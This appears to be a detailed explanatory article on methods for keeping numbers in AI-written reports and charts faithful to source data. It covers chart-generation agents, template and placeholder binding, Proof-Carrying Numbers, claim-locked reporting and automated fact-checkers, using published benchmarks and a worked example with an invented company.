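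The scores don't measure the share of bars that would be wrong in a typical business chart. A task required 318 source values on average, and a model could lose many points by leaving some out of its list. This probably happened in the market reports, where the models' average score was higher for calculated values (28) than for the extracted values behind them (15). The matching also ignored labels, so a correct number attached to the wrong company could still count as a match.

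The models did worse when given more of each document. On a sample of 50 tasks with complete company filings, the average score for calculated values was 14, compared with 25 when the models received only the relevant tables. Some charts were also never drawn, though a missing chart is easier to notice than a wrong value in a tidy one. Given the correct data, GPT-5.2's Python programs produced a chart 77 per cent of the time and its web pages did so 98 per cent of the time.

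### Pausing the text to make a chart

*EvidFuse*, published in January 2026, describes a system that makes charts as it writes the text. The system divides the work between two *agents*, which are models that can use other software or hand tasks to each other.

1. The analysis agent examines the data tables and writes an overview of them.
2. The writer plans an outline from the overview and the user's request, and starts drafting.
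3. When the writer needs evidence for its next claim, it writes a request for a chart between two special markers. The closing marker makes the software pause the writer.
4. The analysis agent selects the tables and the type of chart, writes a plotting program, improves it after inspecting the result, and adds a caption.
5. The software inserts the chart and caption into the draft, and the writer continues with both in view.

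For the invented company, the writer might request a chart of revenue by region. It would receive two pairs of bars and a caption such as "The North rose from 412.6 to 438.9 million dollars, while the South fell from 187.3 to 171.8 million." The writer can then use the caption's numbers in its next sentence. If the caption gives only the trend, the writer may have to estimate the numbers from the picture. Returning a small table of the plotted values with each chart would remove the need to estimate.

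The researchers tested the system on data from 60 published reports, 20 each from Tableau Public, Our World in Data and USAFacts. They compared it with two other systems, one for each of the other orders, and with a model that wrote the text and chart instructions in a single pass. GPT-4.1 and human evaluators ranked the four reports on each topic from 1 (best) to 4. The table gives the average ranks for consistency between text and charts across the three sources.

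| System | Order of work | Rank by GPT-4.1 | Rank by people |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| EvidFuse | Charts during writing | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| Single pass | Text with chart instructions | 2.30 | 2.33 |
| DataNarrative | Text first | 2.55 | 2.67 |
| DeepAnalyze | Charts first | 4.00 | 3.96 |

The two columns cover different reports, because the reports GPT-4.1 ranked here were written by a smaller model than the ones people ranked. The rankings still agree, which is good evidence that readers find EvidFuse's text and charts more consistent. But rankings don't show how many numbers are wrong, since a report with ten errors can come first if the other three seem worse.

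The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the order of work, since the systems differ in many other ways. An *ablation*, which removes one part of a system to measure its effect, could isolate it. The paper includes one, but its numbers are almost identical to those in a table where people rank the four complete systems. At least one of those tables is almost certainly wrong, so neither is safe to cite.

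*CogGen* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Its full system drafts the text together with a short description of each chart, covering its title, type, axes, source and purpose, and can revise both before another agent draws the chart. The alternative version finished all the text before planning any charts. GPT-5 scored the text-first version against the full system on a scale where 0.5 means they are equal. It gave the text-first version 0.463 for alignment between text and charts, but 0.517 for depth of analysis, slightly better than the full system. Writing the text first therefore seems to harm agreement between text and charts, though modestly in this test.

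Making charts during writing takes longer. On the Tableau data, EvidFuse needed about 42 model calls and 16 minutes per report, compared with 4 calls and 2.4 minutes for the single pass. DataNarrative, which has several stages, took 13 minutes, so the extra time is small for someone who already uses a system like it.

### Planning charts before finding the data

In these examples, the system starts with the data, but a *deep research* system starts with only a question, searches the web and writes a long report from what it finds. Such systems often plan their charts before checking what data are available. A system might plan a line chart of the invented company's regional revenue from 2020 to 2025 and then find figures for only the last two years.

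In *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research*, Yue, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether checking the finished charts solves this problem. They built a typical system that plans its charts in advance, and examined 20 of its reports. The evidence the system had collected supported 11.1 per cent of the plotted values before checking and 19.2 per cent after. The checker could correct a value if the right one was already in the evidence, but couldn't search for more data or change the chart's plan.

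A stricter checker wouldn't have fixed these charts, because it could only remove a chart with unsupported values, not replace it with one that the available data supported. When the researchers applied a perfect filter, keeping only charts whose every value they could trace to the evidence, the average number of charts per report fell from 6.00 to 1.45. A model judge's score for how well the reports integrated charts also fell, from 2.82 to 1.73 out of 5.

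Their alternative, Frame-Evidence Co-Adaptation (FECA), published in October 2026, gives each planned chart a fixed purpose, such as showing how revenue changed in each region, and a *frame* that can change. The frame specifies what to measure, how to divide it, and which places and years to include.

The system searches for data that fit the frame and copies the numbers from their sources. A model then accepts the chart if the numbers fit the frame. Otherwise, it revises the frame to suit the available data, and the system searches again. For the invented company, the model could replace the line chart for 2020 to 2025 with a bar chart for 2024 and 2025. If the web contained no regional figures, it would drop the chart. The system also drops any chart it can't support after four rounds.

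The system draws charts only after they have been accepted, and the drawing step is not allowed to change their values. The system then revises the outline to match the charts and writes the text. FECA therefore works from data to charts to text, and it doesn't commit to a chart before seeing the data.

The system accepted only 24.5 per cent of its initial frames in the first round. It accepted another 54.1 per cent in later rounds and dropped the rest. Repeated searches for fixed frames raised the number of charts per report from 3.16 with a single search to 4.46, but lowered the share of values that the researchers could verify from 77.66 to 70.26 per cent. When the system also revised the frames, it produced 8.63 charts per report, and the researchers could verify 86.08 per cent of the values.

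### An audit of charts on 100 topics

Yue and colleagues compared FECA with six other systems on 100 topics: CogGen, Multimodal DeepResearcher, the general research system EvoScientist, the commercial deep research systems of OpenAI and Perplexity, and the system from *TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026). The *TVIR* system finds data and draws the charts with code before it writes each section, and it keeps links to the sources.

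GPT-5.4, acting as the auditor, read the values from each chart and compared them with the source the report supplied. If that source wasn't enough to check a value, it searched the web. A value counted as correct if its measure, unit, subject and period matched the source and the number was within 10 per cent. In the table, "contradicted" means the auditor found a source with a different value, and "not found" means it found no matching evidence. The last column is a model judge's separate score for whether each chart was connected to the surrounding text and supported it.

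| System | Verified correct (%) | Contradicted (%) | Not found (%) | Figure-text consistency (out of 5) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FECA | 86.08 | 1.58 | 12.34 | 4.37 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 63.16 | 15.38 | 21.46 | 4.42 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 58.57 | 10.19 | 31.24 | 4.21 |
| TVIR | 37.39 | 17.84 | 44.77 | 4.31 |
| EvoScientist | 29.15 | 21.21 | 49.64 | 2.77 |
| Multimodal DeepResearcher | 9.73 | 13.46 | 76.81 | 2.77 |
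| CogGen | 9.34 | 9.64 | 81.02 | 3.45 |

The 10 per cent tolerance is generous enough to pass a chart in which the North's revenue fell from 440 to 400 million dollars, when it actually rose from 412.6 to 438.9 million. The auditor may also have misread some charts. These weaknesses applied to every system, so they are unlikely to explain FECA's large lead, but they make the exact percentages less certain.

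FECA, TVIR, CogGen and the other two systems that the researchers ran themselves all used GPT-4.1 for most of their work, while the commercial systems used their own models. The table is therefore a good comparison of methods among those five systems. But GPT-4.1 is an old model by late 2026, so the table doesn't show how TVIR or CogGen would perform with a current one.

A value the auditor couldn't find may still be correct. This matters especially for CogGen, because only 26 per cent of its charts came with a source and the auditor had to search the web for most of its values. In their own test, Tian and colleagues reported that checking the plotted data reduced CogGen's rate of invented chart data from 67 to 28 per cent. They let the system read and summarise full web pages, whereas Yue and colleagues limited the initial search to two rounds of three queries, so CogGen may have had less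 evidence in the later audit. The gap between the two results is still a good reason to test such a system on one's own topics before relying on its charts.

FECA has a higher percentage of verified values, but its reports contain so much more data that they also have more values the auditor couldn't confirm. FECA averaged 8.63 charts per report with 21.05 values each, or about 182 values per report. OpenAI's system averaged 2.65 charts with 4.22 values each, or about 11. Applying the verified shares to these totals leaves about 25 unconfirmed values per report for FECA and 4 for OpenAI. Checking them all would take more work with FECA, though its reports are also much richer.

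The gap between FECA and OpenAI's system was smaller in human judgments than in the audit. Three graduate students compared anonymous reports on 20 topics. On the accuracy of the numbers, they preferred FECA on 7 topics and OpenAI's system on 5, with 8 ties, which is close to even for so few topics. Against TVIR, they preferred FECA on 15 topics and TVIR on 3.

The audit covered only the values in charts. FECA locks those values before drawing, but a model still writes the accompanying text and can miscopy a number or miscalculate a growth rate. The numbers in the text need a separate safeguard, such as software that fills in each one from the data.

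### Charts and text that agree on unsupported values

TVIR scored 4.31 out of 5 for figure-text consistency, almost as high as FECA's score, although the auditor could verify only 37 per cent of its plotted values. EvoScientist and Multimodal DeepResearcher had identical consistency scores, but the share of values verified was three times as high for EvoScientist. Readers therefore can't assume that a chart is right because it agrees with the text.

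TVIR makes its charts before its text, which helps explain its result. The writer receives finished charts with captions and descriptions, so it can easily write text that fits them. But it will also repeat any errors in the charts, and EvidFuse has the same weakness. Making a chart before the text about it makes the two more consistent, but their faithfulness still depends on the data used for the chart.

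Ma and colleagues checked TVIR's charts against their cited sources, and the charts scored 77 to 79 out of 100 with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The better result may be due to their use of stronger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to their scoring method. The judge counted contradictions between a chart and its sources, and may not have counted values missing from the sources. In the audit by Yue and colleagues, about 18 per cent of TVIR's values contradicted the sources, but another 45 per cent had no matching evidence, which a check for contradictions alone would miss.

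Perplexity's system scored 8.35 out of 100 for agreement with its sources in Ma and colleagues' test, while Yue and colleagues verified 58.57 per cent of its values. The tasks and scoring methods differed, so neither figure should serve as a general error rate.

Ma and colleagues also found that a system may not produce all the charts it plans. With GLM-4.7, TVIR planned 8.66 charts per report but produced only 3.33, apparently because it used too many of its allowed steps on searching. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it produced 95 per cent of the planned charts. TVIR writes the text from the finished charts, which should limit references to missing ones. A system that writes the text first could leave such a reference each time a chart fails.

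*Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes PTAH, a system that lets the writer plan images while writing the text. Wherever an image should go, the writer inserts a tag with the image's role and the operation needed to produce it. The software can then reuse an image from the research stage, search for a new one, draw a chart with code or call an image model. A separate verifier agent checks the plan, the evidence and the report.

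The verifier raised PTAH's citation accuracy from 30.29 to 87.53 per cent. A model judge rated the match between PTAH's images and nearby text at 4.79 out of 5. However, the researchers did not count wrong values in its charts, and TVIR's results show why a high agreement score can't replace such a count. Anyone using a system like PTAH for data should restrict its chart tags to plotting code, so that it doesn't generate a revenue chart as an image.

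*Deep-Reporter* (2026) describes a system that finds existing charts and other images on the web, filters them and adds them to the text as it writes. Reusing a chart avoids new plotting errors, but the model may have to read the numbers from an image. It is safest to use such a chart to find the table behind it, which also lets the system draw its own chart and update it if the source revises the data.

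## Filling in numbers from the data instead of letting the model type them

In *data-grounded generation*, ordinary code calculates every figure a report needs and gives each one an identifier. The model writes sentences with placeholders where the figures belong, and software replaces each placeholder with its value. Because the model never types the numbers, it can't miscopy them. This method *binds* every number in the text to a cell of the source data or to a calculation. Tables and charts use these same calculated figures.

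The model doesn't type the digits, but the values are in its context as it writes, so it can still choose whether to write that revenue "edged down" or "slumped".

### The procedure on the example table

Suppose the invented company wants a sentence about the South and the company's total. The code reads the four regional figures and produces a list that includes these entries.

| Identifier | How the code gets it | Stored value | Displayed as |
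|---|---|---:|---|
| `south_2025` | Cell in the table | 171.8 | 171.8 million dollars |
| `south_change` | (171.8 − 187.3) ÷ 187.3 | −0.082755 | 8.3 per cent |
| `south_verb` | Sign of `south_change` | negative | fell |
| `total_2025` | 438.9 + 171.8 | 610.7 | 610.7 million dollars |
| `total_change` | (610.7 − 599.9) ÷ 599.9 | 0.018003 | 1.8 per cent |
| `total_verb` | Sign of `total_change` | positive | rose |

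The model then writes a template:

`Revenue in the South {south_verb} by {south_change} to {south_2025}, while the company's total {total_verb} by {total_change} to {total_2025}.`

The software fills in the numbers to produce the sentence "Revenue in the South fell by 8.3 per cent to 171.8 million dollars, while the company's total rose by 1.8 per cent to 610.7 million dollars." The charting program uses `south_2025` for the height of the South's bar, and the table shows the same value. Values are rounded only for display, so rounding can't distort the growth rates.

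If the accountants correct the South's revenue to 174.2 million dollars, someone changes that one cell and runs the code again. The sentence, table and chart then all show the new revenue and the updated figures that depend on it. The total updates only because the code adds up the regions. If the code read the total from its own cell, all three would still show the old total of 610.7 million dollars.

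The verb needs a placeholder too, because a larger correction can turn a fall into a rise. If the South's revenue is corrected to 189.1 million, it rose by 1.0 per cent. A template with "fell" typed into it would report a fall of 1.0 per cent, but `{south_verb}` changes to "rose". The word "while" still suggests a contrast that no longer exists, so the software should send a sentence back for rewriting whenever one of its verbs changes. It also needs a rule for changes that round to zero, or it will print "rose by 0.0 per cent".

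In *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which describes work from autumn 2023, code calculated the daily percentage changes in a share's price and trading volume, chose "increase" or "decrease", and put the results into a sentence for the model to summarise. This removed errors of arithmetic and sign, but the model could still miscopy the numbers into its summary.

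In some languages, the inserted words also need different endings. The software in *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (2026) changes German names to fit the grammar, such as "Fehling" to "Fehlings". It also records the exact position of each inserted item. In a business report, this record would let a reader click on 171.8 and see the table cell it came from.

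### From statistical reports to language models

Statisticians filled in numbers this way long before language models. Sweave, which Friedrich Leisch introduced in 2002 for the statistical language R, lets an author put calculations inside the text of a report. Sweave runs them and prints the results each time it builds the document.

Some institutions now require authors to generate at least some of their numbers with code. According to BITSS's *The World Bank's Reproducible Research Initiative*, authors publishing in the World Bank's main working paper series must first supply code that creates all their tables and charts, and a team checks that it works. Authors can still mistype a number in the prose.

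Another approach used hand-written templates, which protect strongly against invented figures but take a lot of work and can sound robotic. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SymGen, a method in which a language model writes the template instead. The model receives the data as named fields and writes a field's name wherever its value should appear.

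In 20 summaries of basketball games, GPT-3.5 chose the right field for 99.77 per cent of its references and GPT-4 for 99.52 per cent. The researchers also searched the data for each value in the finished text and linked it to every match. Only 35 to 46 per cent of those links were right, because the same small numbers appear many times in a basketball table. Recording where each number comes from during writing is therefore much more accurate than working it out afterwards.

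Sometimes a model referred to a field that didn't exist, and the software printed "undefined". In each of the tests on biographies and basketball, this happened in at most 4 per cent of texts. This error is easy to find, unlike a plausible wrong number.

### How much it helps to calculate first

Binding has two parts, calculating the figures in code and having software insert them. In *Think Fast, Talk Smart*, Cheng, Han and Sun (2026) of the sleep technology company Eight Sleep tested the first part on its own to produce short messages about users' sleep. Their code compared each measurement with the user's average, chose which measurement to report, and decided which explanations the records supported. A model then wrote the message from these facts, typing the numbers itself.

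They compared this with two ways of giving the model the whole job in one request, using 280 nights of data from 20 users. The first request contained the raw data and rules. The second added worked examples, tidy tables and instructions to keep to the data. The table shows the percentage of numbers in the output that the data didn't support.

| Model | Data and rules | With examples and tables | Code calculates first |
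|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 nano | 54.2 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 20.7 | 21.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15.5 | 38.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.5 | 37.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 26.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.2 | 14.9 | 0.4 |

In one faulty message, a user had slept 5 hours 47 minutes, "down 1h 38m" from the average. The average was 6 hours 56 minutes, so the real difference was 1 hour 9 minutes.

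When a model did only the comparisons and code did the rest, the average error rate rose from 0.7 to 16.9 per cent. When code did all the analysis but a model prepared the list of facts for the writing model, the rate was 4.8 per cent. The code should therefore pass the list to the writing model without another model summarising it.

These tests cover one company's messages, and the larger models in the table are no longer the strongest available. But the gap is wide for every model except GPT-5 nano with examples. Most of the benefit evidently comes from moving the calculations into code, and placeholders would remove much of the remaining 0.7 per cent.

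### Reports built from verified statements

The sleep messages follow a fixed pattern, so the company knew in advance what to calculate, but an analyst with an unfamiliar database doesn't know this. *Structured Composition of Verifiable Atomic Insights for Table-to-Report Generation* (Lin, Liu and Tang, 2026) describes a system that calculates a very large number of results and keeps the interesting ones.

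The system fills in eight kinds of database query: highest value, lowest value, average, sum, count, comparison of groups, correlation and trend. It runs them on all reasonable combinations of columns and saves each result as an *atomic insight*, a record of the query, its result, the columns involved and a one-sentence description. For the invented company, one description might be "The South took in 171.8 million dollars in 2025", and anyone can rerun the saved query to confirm it.

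Statistical rules and a small trained model then discard about 85 per cent of these records. For instance, the rules keep a correlation only if its coefficient is above 0.6 or below -0.6 and its p-value is below 0.05. The system links related records, and GPT-5.5 combines them into larger findings and writes the report.

On T2R-Bench, a test of reports written from industrial tables, the system scored 83.5 per cent overall, compared with 64.61 per cent for GPT-5.5 alone. Numerical accuracy improved most, by 26.48 points. The verified records may not have caused the improvement. When GPT-5.5 simply joined the atomic insights into a report, the overall score was also 64.61 per cent. Either the records did not help until the system combined them, or the paper lists one result under two names.

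GPT-5.5 still types the sentences in the final report, although Lin and colleagues call the report fully verifiable. A query can confirm that the model received the right number, but not that it copied the number correctly. Queries also can't confirm explanations. In the paper's example, North China's revenue lags "likely because" 38 per cent of its deliveries are late, compared with 12 per cent in East China. Queries can verify both percentages, but the causal explanation rests on a statistical test of which series moves first and on a model's judgment that the cause is plausible.

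### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A system can also let the model type the number and check it just before display. This is the approach of Proof-Carrying Numbers, the protocol that Solatorio published at the World Bank in September 2025. The model receives each value as a *claim*, a record with an identifier and details such as the year and unit. The model has to put a tag around every number it takes from the data:

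`The South took in <claim id="s25">171.8</claim> million dollars in 2025.`

The software that displays the answer looks up `s25`, compares the typed number with the stored one under the chosen matching rule, and gives it one of three labels.

- *Verified*: the tag points to a claim and the number matches it. The reader sees a tick and can look up the source.
- *Flagged*: the number has a tag but fails the check. The reader sees a warning.
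- *Bare*: the number has no tag. It appears without any mark, and the reader should treat it as unchecked.

The display software runs the check, so a tick or the word "verified" typed by the model has no effect on the result. The World Bank's *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers* points out that instructing a model to use only the supplied data does not ensure that it will. The protocol assumes that models will sometimes fail to follow such instructions, including the instruction to add tags.

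Solatorio proves several properties of the checker. The main one, *soundness*, can be written as

$$t \text{ is Verified} \;\Rightarrow\; R(t, c; \Pi) = 1 \text{ for some } c \in C$$

Here $t$ is a tagged number, $C$ is the set of claims the model received, $\Pi$ is the list of permitted matching rules, and $R$ equals 1 when the number matches the claim under one of those rules. A number gets a tick only if it matches a value in the data.

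The other theorems show that a correctly tagged number that passes the check always gets its tick, while one with no tag, an unknown identifier or a failed match never does. Making the rules stricter can only remove ticks. If the data provider also signs its claims cryptographically, nobody can alter one unnoticed without breaking the cryptography.

The proofs are short because each property follows almost directly from how the checker works. They are still useful to developers because they hold even after a switch to a different model. But they cover only the checker, so they don't show how often a model will tag its numbers or choose the right tag.

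The protocol is now in use. The World Bank's *Data360 Chat*, an architecture document from May 2026, describes a chatbot for staff questions about development data that includes the protocol's display components. The World Bank's *Data AI Chatbot* offers the same software to other organisations, with optional labels, and Solatorio's code is public in JavaScript and Python. None of these sources gives error rates or tagging rates, so the evidence for the protocol is still mainly its design and proofs.

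The chatbot also draws charts. According to the World Bank's *Data360 MCP*, which documents the chatbot's data service, a model requests a chart and the numbers for its text in separate calls. If the calls specify different years or indicators, the chart and the text can disagree even though both match the database. Saving the result of one call and using it for both the chart and the text would prevent this.

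### A right number in a wrong sentence

The soundness condition covers the number and the claim, but not the surrounding words. In each sentence below, suppose the model has tagged 171.8 as `s25`, the South's revenue in 2025.

| Sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| The North took in 171.8 million dollars in 2025. | The region |
| The South took in 171.8 million dollars in 2024. | The year |
| The South made a profit of 171.8 million dollars in 2025. | The measure |
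| Revenue in the South rose to 171.8 million dollars in 2025. | The verb |
| The South took in 171.8 billion dollars in 2025. | The unit |

The checker would give 171.8 a tick in all five rows. It misses the last error because the word "billion" is outside the tag, where Solatorio's sample instructions also put the unit. Placeholders allow the same kind of mistake, since a model can write "The North took in `{south_2025}`". Software that inserts the unit along with the number can at least prevent the error in the last row.

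The tick may even make the first four errors harder to notice. Solatorio warns that readers could take it as approval of the whole statement. Showing readers the source doesn't necessarily help them find errors either. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to look for errors in basketball summaries. The researchers had made each error by swapping a reference to one field for a reference to another with a similar value, so every wrong number was still a real number from the table. People who could hover over a number to see its source took 20 per cent less time on average, but they were no more likely to find the errors.

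Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often such errors happen with automatic templates in *Provenance Before Prose*. They used published clinical trials in which a treatment had significantly increased or decreased some outcome. In the template method, a model chooses the values for each slot and software writes them out. In the researchers' own method, *claim-locked reporting*, software fixes the whole claim before the model writes anything, including the numbers, the evidence they come from, the direction of the effect and how strongly the text may state it. The model adds only connecting sentences.

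Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 120 reports with each method. Reviewers checked whether each report gave the direction correctly, without knowing which method had produced it.

| Method | Correct | Reversed | Unclear |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Free writing | 103 | 14 | 3 |
| Free writing with citations to the evidence | 102 | 6 | 12 |
| Template with values chosen by the model | 102 | 17 | 1 |
| Claim-locked reporting | 116 | 0 | 4 |

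Reports written with the template reversed the direction in 14.3 per cent of the cases where they stated one clearly, no better than free writing at 12.0 per cent. The zero for claim-locked reporting is partly by design, because software prints the direction from the record. The 120 reports also come from only 30 trials, each written up four times. Even so, the comparison with the template is strong evidence that software has to control the claim as well as the digits.

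The same researchers give an example of how a sentence can mislead even when its number, subject and verb are right. In a brain-imaging study, 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between people with obesity and people of normal weight. After the analysis accounted for body mass index, which had defined the two groups, only 8 still differed. Reporting only the first number would suggest that obesity has an effect separate from body mass index. The locked claim includes both numbers and a ban on phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

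For the invented company, locking the claim would mean replacing `{south_2025}` with a placeholder for a whole sentence, such as `{south_revenue_sentence}`, which prints "Revenue in the South fell by 8.3 per cent to 171.8 million dollars in 2025". The model could choose where to put the sentence and write the text around it, but it couldn't attribute the figure to the North.

### What binding costs

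Locked sentences make stiff prose if every paragraph consists of them. It is reasonable to lock only the most important claims, such as those in the summary, and use ordinary placeholders elsewhere. Placeholders seem to do little harm to style, though older models had trouble with them. When Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 32 questions about companies' finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers in ordinary prose but only 21 with placeholders. GPT-4 went from 30 to 28, and current models probably lose less. Locking claims can also save time and money because the model has less to read and write. Fan and colleagues found that claim-locked reports on brain imaging took 77 seconds to generate, compared with 112 for free writing.

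Numbers that the model writes outside the system are a more serious problem. If it forgets a tag, that number goes unlabelled, and if it forgets many, readers may stop paying attention to the labels. Solatorio mentions early experiments in which models tagged a reasonable share of their numbers, but gives no figures. With placeholders, the software can reject any template that contains a digit. It should also look for quantities written in words, such as "doubled", "a third" and "both regions", which are as easy to get wrong.

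The text may also need a figure that has no identifier because nobody has calculated it, such as the North's 71.9 per cent share of revenue in 2025. Proof-Carrying Numbers doesn't yet cover derived numbers, so the share would have to appear without a claim attached or be added as a claim of its own. SymGen lets the model write a formula in the placeholder, such as `{north_2025 / total_2025}`, and the software does the arithmetic.

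This worked fairly well on school mathematics problems with large numbers. GPT-4 solved 75.0 per cent of them when it put formulas in the text, 64.0 per cent when it did the arithmetic itself, and 79.5 per cent when it wrote a complete program. A formula can still be wrong, for example if it divides by the 2024 total. But a reviewer can see that mistake in the formula, whereas they can't tell how a typed "73.2 per cent" was calculated.

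### When the calculation is wrong

Binding makes every part of a report repeat the code's mistakes. If the formula for `south_change` divides by 171.8 instead of 187.3, the prose, the table and the chart will all show a fall of 9.0 per cent. Proof-Carrying Numbers will also mark the 9.0 as verified if the system has stored it as a claim.

The risk is greater when a model writes the code. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5, with extended thinking switched off, on 30 questions about data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. The model wrote a program for each question, and Necula repeated the test three times under four conditions. An answer counted as correct only if the data selection, values, unit and form of the result were all right.

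| What the model received | Correct (%) | Wrong answers among programs that ran (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The question and the dataset's name | 27.8 | 64.8 |
| Also a description of the dataset's codes and units | 51.1 | 33.3 |
| Also up to three attempts, with error messages | 76.7 | 23.3 |
| Also up to three attempts, without error messages | 76.7 | 20.7 |

The description of the dataset reduced the number of programs that selected the wrong data from 39 to 4 out of 90. More attempts also helped, but error messages did not, because they show that a program has crashed but not that it has used the wrong population or year.

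Even in the two best conditions, about one program in five ran normally but gave a wrong answer. Some of these answers were wrong only in form, such as a badly structured ranking. In the condition with error messages, 12 of the 21 wrong answers had the wrong unit, values or data selection, and these are the errors that would put a false statement in a report.

One advantage of code over prose is that a person can check it once and use it many times. A company that publishes the same report every month can test its formulas on a month with known results, and after that only the data change. The code can also include checks that run each time, confirming that the regions add up to the published total and the shares add up to 100 per cent. Neither check would catch the wrong divisor in `south_change`, so someone still has to read the formulas. The example table has only a handful of them, however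 many sentences use them.

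## Checking a draft against its source data

Most drafts contain numbers that a model typed itself, and someone has to check them before publication. If the source data are available, software can calculate the correct value for each claim and compare it with the draft. The procedure has six steps.

1. Find the numeric claims, including those without digits, such as "both regions grew".
2. Settle the entity, period and unit of each claim. These may be in an earlier sentence or a heading.
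3. Write a query or formula that calculates the value from the source data.
4. Run it.
5. Compare the result with the draft under a stated matching rule.
6. Report the claim as supported, contradicted or undecidable, and show the query and its result.

A language model can do the first three steps, and ordinary software can do the rest. *Evergreen* (Lee, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses one model call to split sentences into single claims and another to replace vague references, such as pronouns, with full names.

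Some time periods are ambiguous. *Thucy* (Theologitis and Suciu, 2025) notes that a "quarter" may follow the calendar or a financial year, and that the best clue is often how dates are stored in the data. If the data don't show which one applies, the checker should call the claim undecidable instead of guessing.

### Three sentences and their queries

Suppose a model writes three sentences about the invented company. The checker has the figures in a database table called `revenue`, which has one row for each region and year but no rows for the totals.

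The first sentence is "The South took in 187.3 million dollars in 2025." It names the entity, period and unit, so the query is simple:

`SELECT amount FROM revenue WHERE region = 'South' AND year = 2025`

The result is 171.8, which contradicts the claim. The report should also identify 187.3 as the 2024 figure so that the writer can see what went wrong.

The second sentence is "The North's share of revenue rose by 3.1 percentage points." It gives no period, but the table covers only two years, so the change must be from 2024 to 2025. The formula is

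$$\frac{438.9}{438.9+171.8}-\frac{412.6}{412.6+187.3}=0.0309$$

or 3.09 percentage points. This rounds to 3.1, so the claim is supported.

The third sentence, "Revenue in the South continued to fall in 2025", contains no quantity but makes two comparisons. The first, that revenue was lower in 2025 than in 2024, is correct. The second, implied by "continued", is that revenue also fell in 2024, which can't be checked because the table has no figure for 2023. The sentence is therefore undecidable, but replacing "continued to fall" with "fell" would make it supported.

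The query for 2023 returns nothing, which the software must treat as a missing value. If it treats the empty result as zero, it will calculate that revenue rose from zero to 187.3 million dollars in 2024 and wrongly mark the sentence as contradicted. When a sentence contains several claims, one contradicted claim makes the whole sentence wrong, and the sentence counts as supported only if every claim passes.

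### The same check on a chart

Each value in a chart is also a numeric claim. In a bar chart, the labels give the entity and period, the axis title gives the unit, and the height of the bar gives the value. A bar labelled "South, 2025" with a height of 187.3 fails the same query as the first sentence.

The checker should take a chart's values from the finished chart in the plotting software, because the program may have changed them after loading the data. Suppose the program sorts the 2025 revenues from smallest to largest but leaves the labels in their original order. The chart then shows 171.8 million dollars for the North and 438.9 million for the South. Both numbers are in the table, so the checker will catch the error only if it compares each value together with its label. It should also count the bars, since a chart called "Revenue by region" is wrong if it omits a region.

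If the chart exists only as an image, a model has to estimate its values first, and the matching rule needs a tolerance for reading errors.

### Early systems and what is still hard

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) introduced AggChecker, which marks suspicious numbers in an article much as a spell-checker marks words. It takes keywords from the sentence, nearby text and headlines, and matches them to columns and values in the database. It then combines these into possible queries and runs tens of thousands of them for a typical article. A claim passes if the result of the most likely query rounds to the number in the text.

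Researchers tested one checking method on 53 published articles and data summaries. Of the 392 claims in them, 12 per cent were wrong. One article about American football counted three lifetime bans for repeated substance abuse, but the data showed four. Its author explained that the data had changed after publication.

Without human help, AggChecker found about 34 of 48 wrong claims (70.8 per cent), but it also flagged about 60 correct ones, so only 36.2 per cent of the claims it flagged were wrong. It worked much better as an aid to human checkers. Eight people checked claims about six times as fast when they could choose among its suggested queries as when they wrote their own. They also found every error, though the articles in that test contained only three.

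Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) published *TabFact*, a set of 118,275 statements about 16,573 small Wikipedia tables, which became the standard test for checking claims against tables. They tried one checker that gave the table to a language model as text, and another that searched for a short program expressing the statement and then ran it. Both were right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. The second checker found the right program among its candidates for less than 30 per cent of statements, so it often reached the right verdict using a wrong program.

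Checking statements against small tables is no longer a serious problem. Theologitis and Suciu's system scored 94.3 per cent on TabFact in December 2025, and it returns the queries behind each verdict so that readers can rerun them. But Chen and colleagues excluded from TabFact any statements that a table can neither confirm nor refute, because annotators often disagreed about them and confused them with false ones.

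Claims that the data can neither confirm nor refute are still difficult to check, as are claims about large databases. *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on claims about databases that averaged 4.6 million records, far too many for a model to read. The models could run SQL queries, but 17 of them were right less than 55 per cent of the time. GPT-5-mini did best, at 82.7 per cent, but the test didn't include the largest commercial models.

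GPT-5-mini's queries ran and returned results 93 per cent of the time, so most of its mistakes came from querying the database for the wrong thing. It recognised 78 per cent of the undecidable claims, but 29 per cent of the claims it called contradicted were supported or undecidable. Some open models instead called too many claims undecidable, and a Qwen3 model did this with about half of the decidable claims.

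### Keeping the check independent of the draft

AggChecker rates a possible query as more likely to be the right one if it returns the number in the text. This usually helps, because most published numbers are correct. It raised the share of claims for which the top-ranked query was right from 10.7 per cent to 53.1 per cent.

Favouring queries whose results match the claimed number also helps wrong numbers pass. For "The South took in 187.3 million dollars in 2025", the query for 2024 returns exactly 187.3, so the checker may choose that query and approve the sentence. In Jo and colleagues' test, favouring matches reduced the share of errors found from 93.8 to 70.8 per cent. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks, because without this preference the system flagged nearly nine claims in ten.

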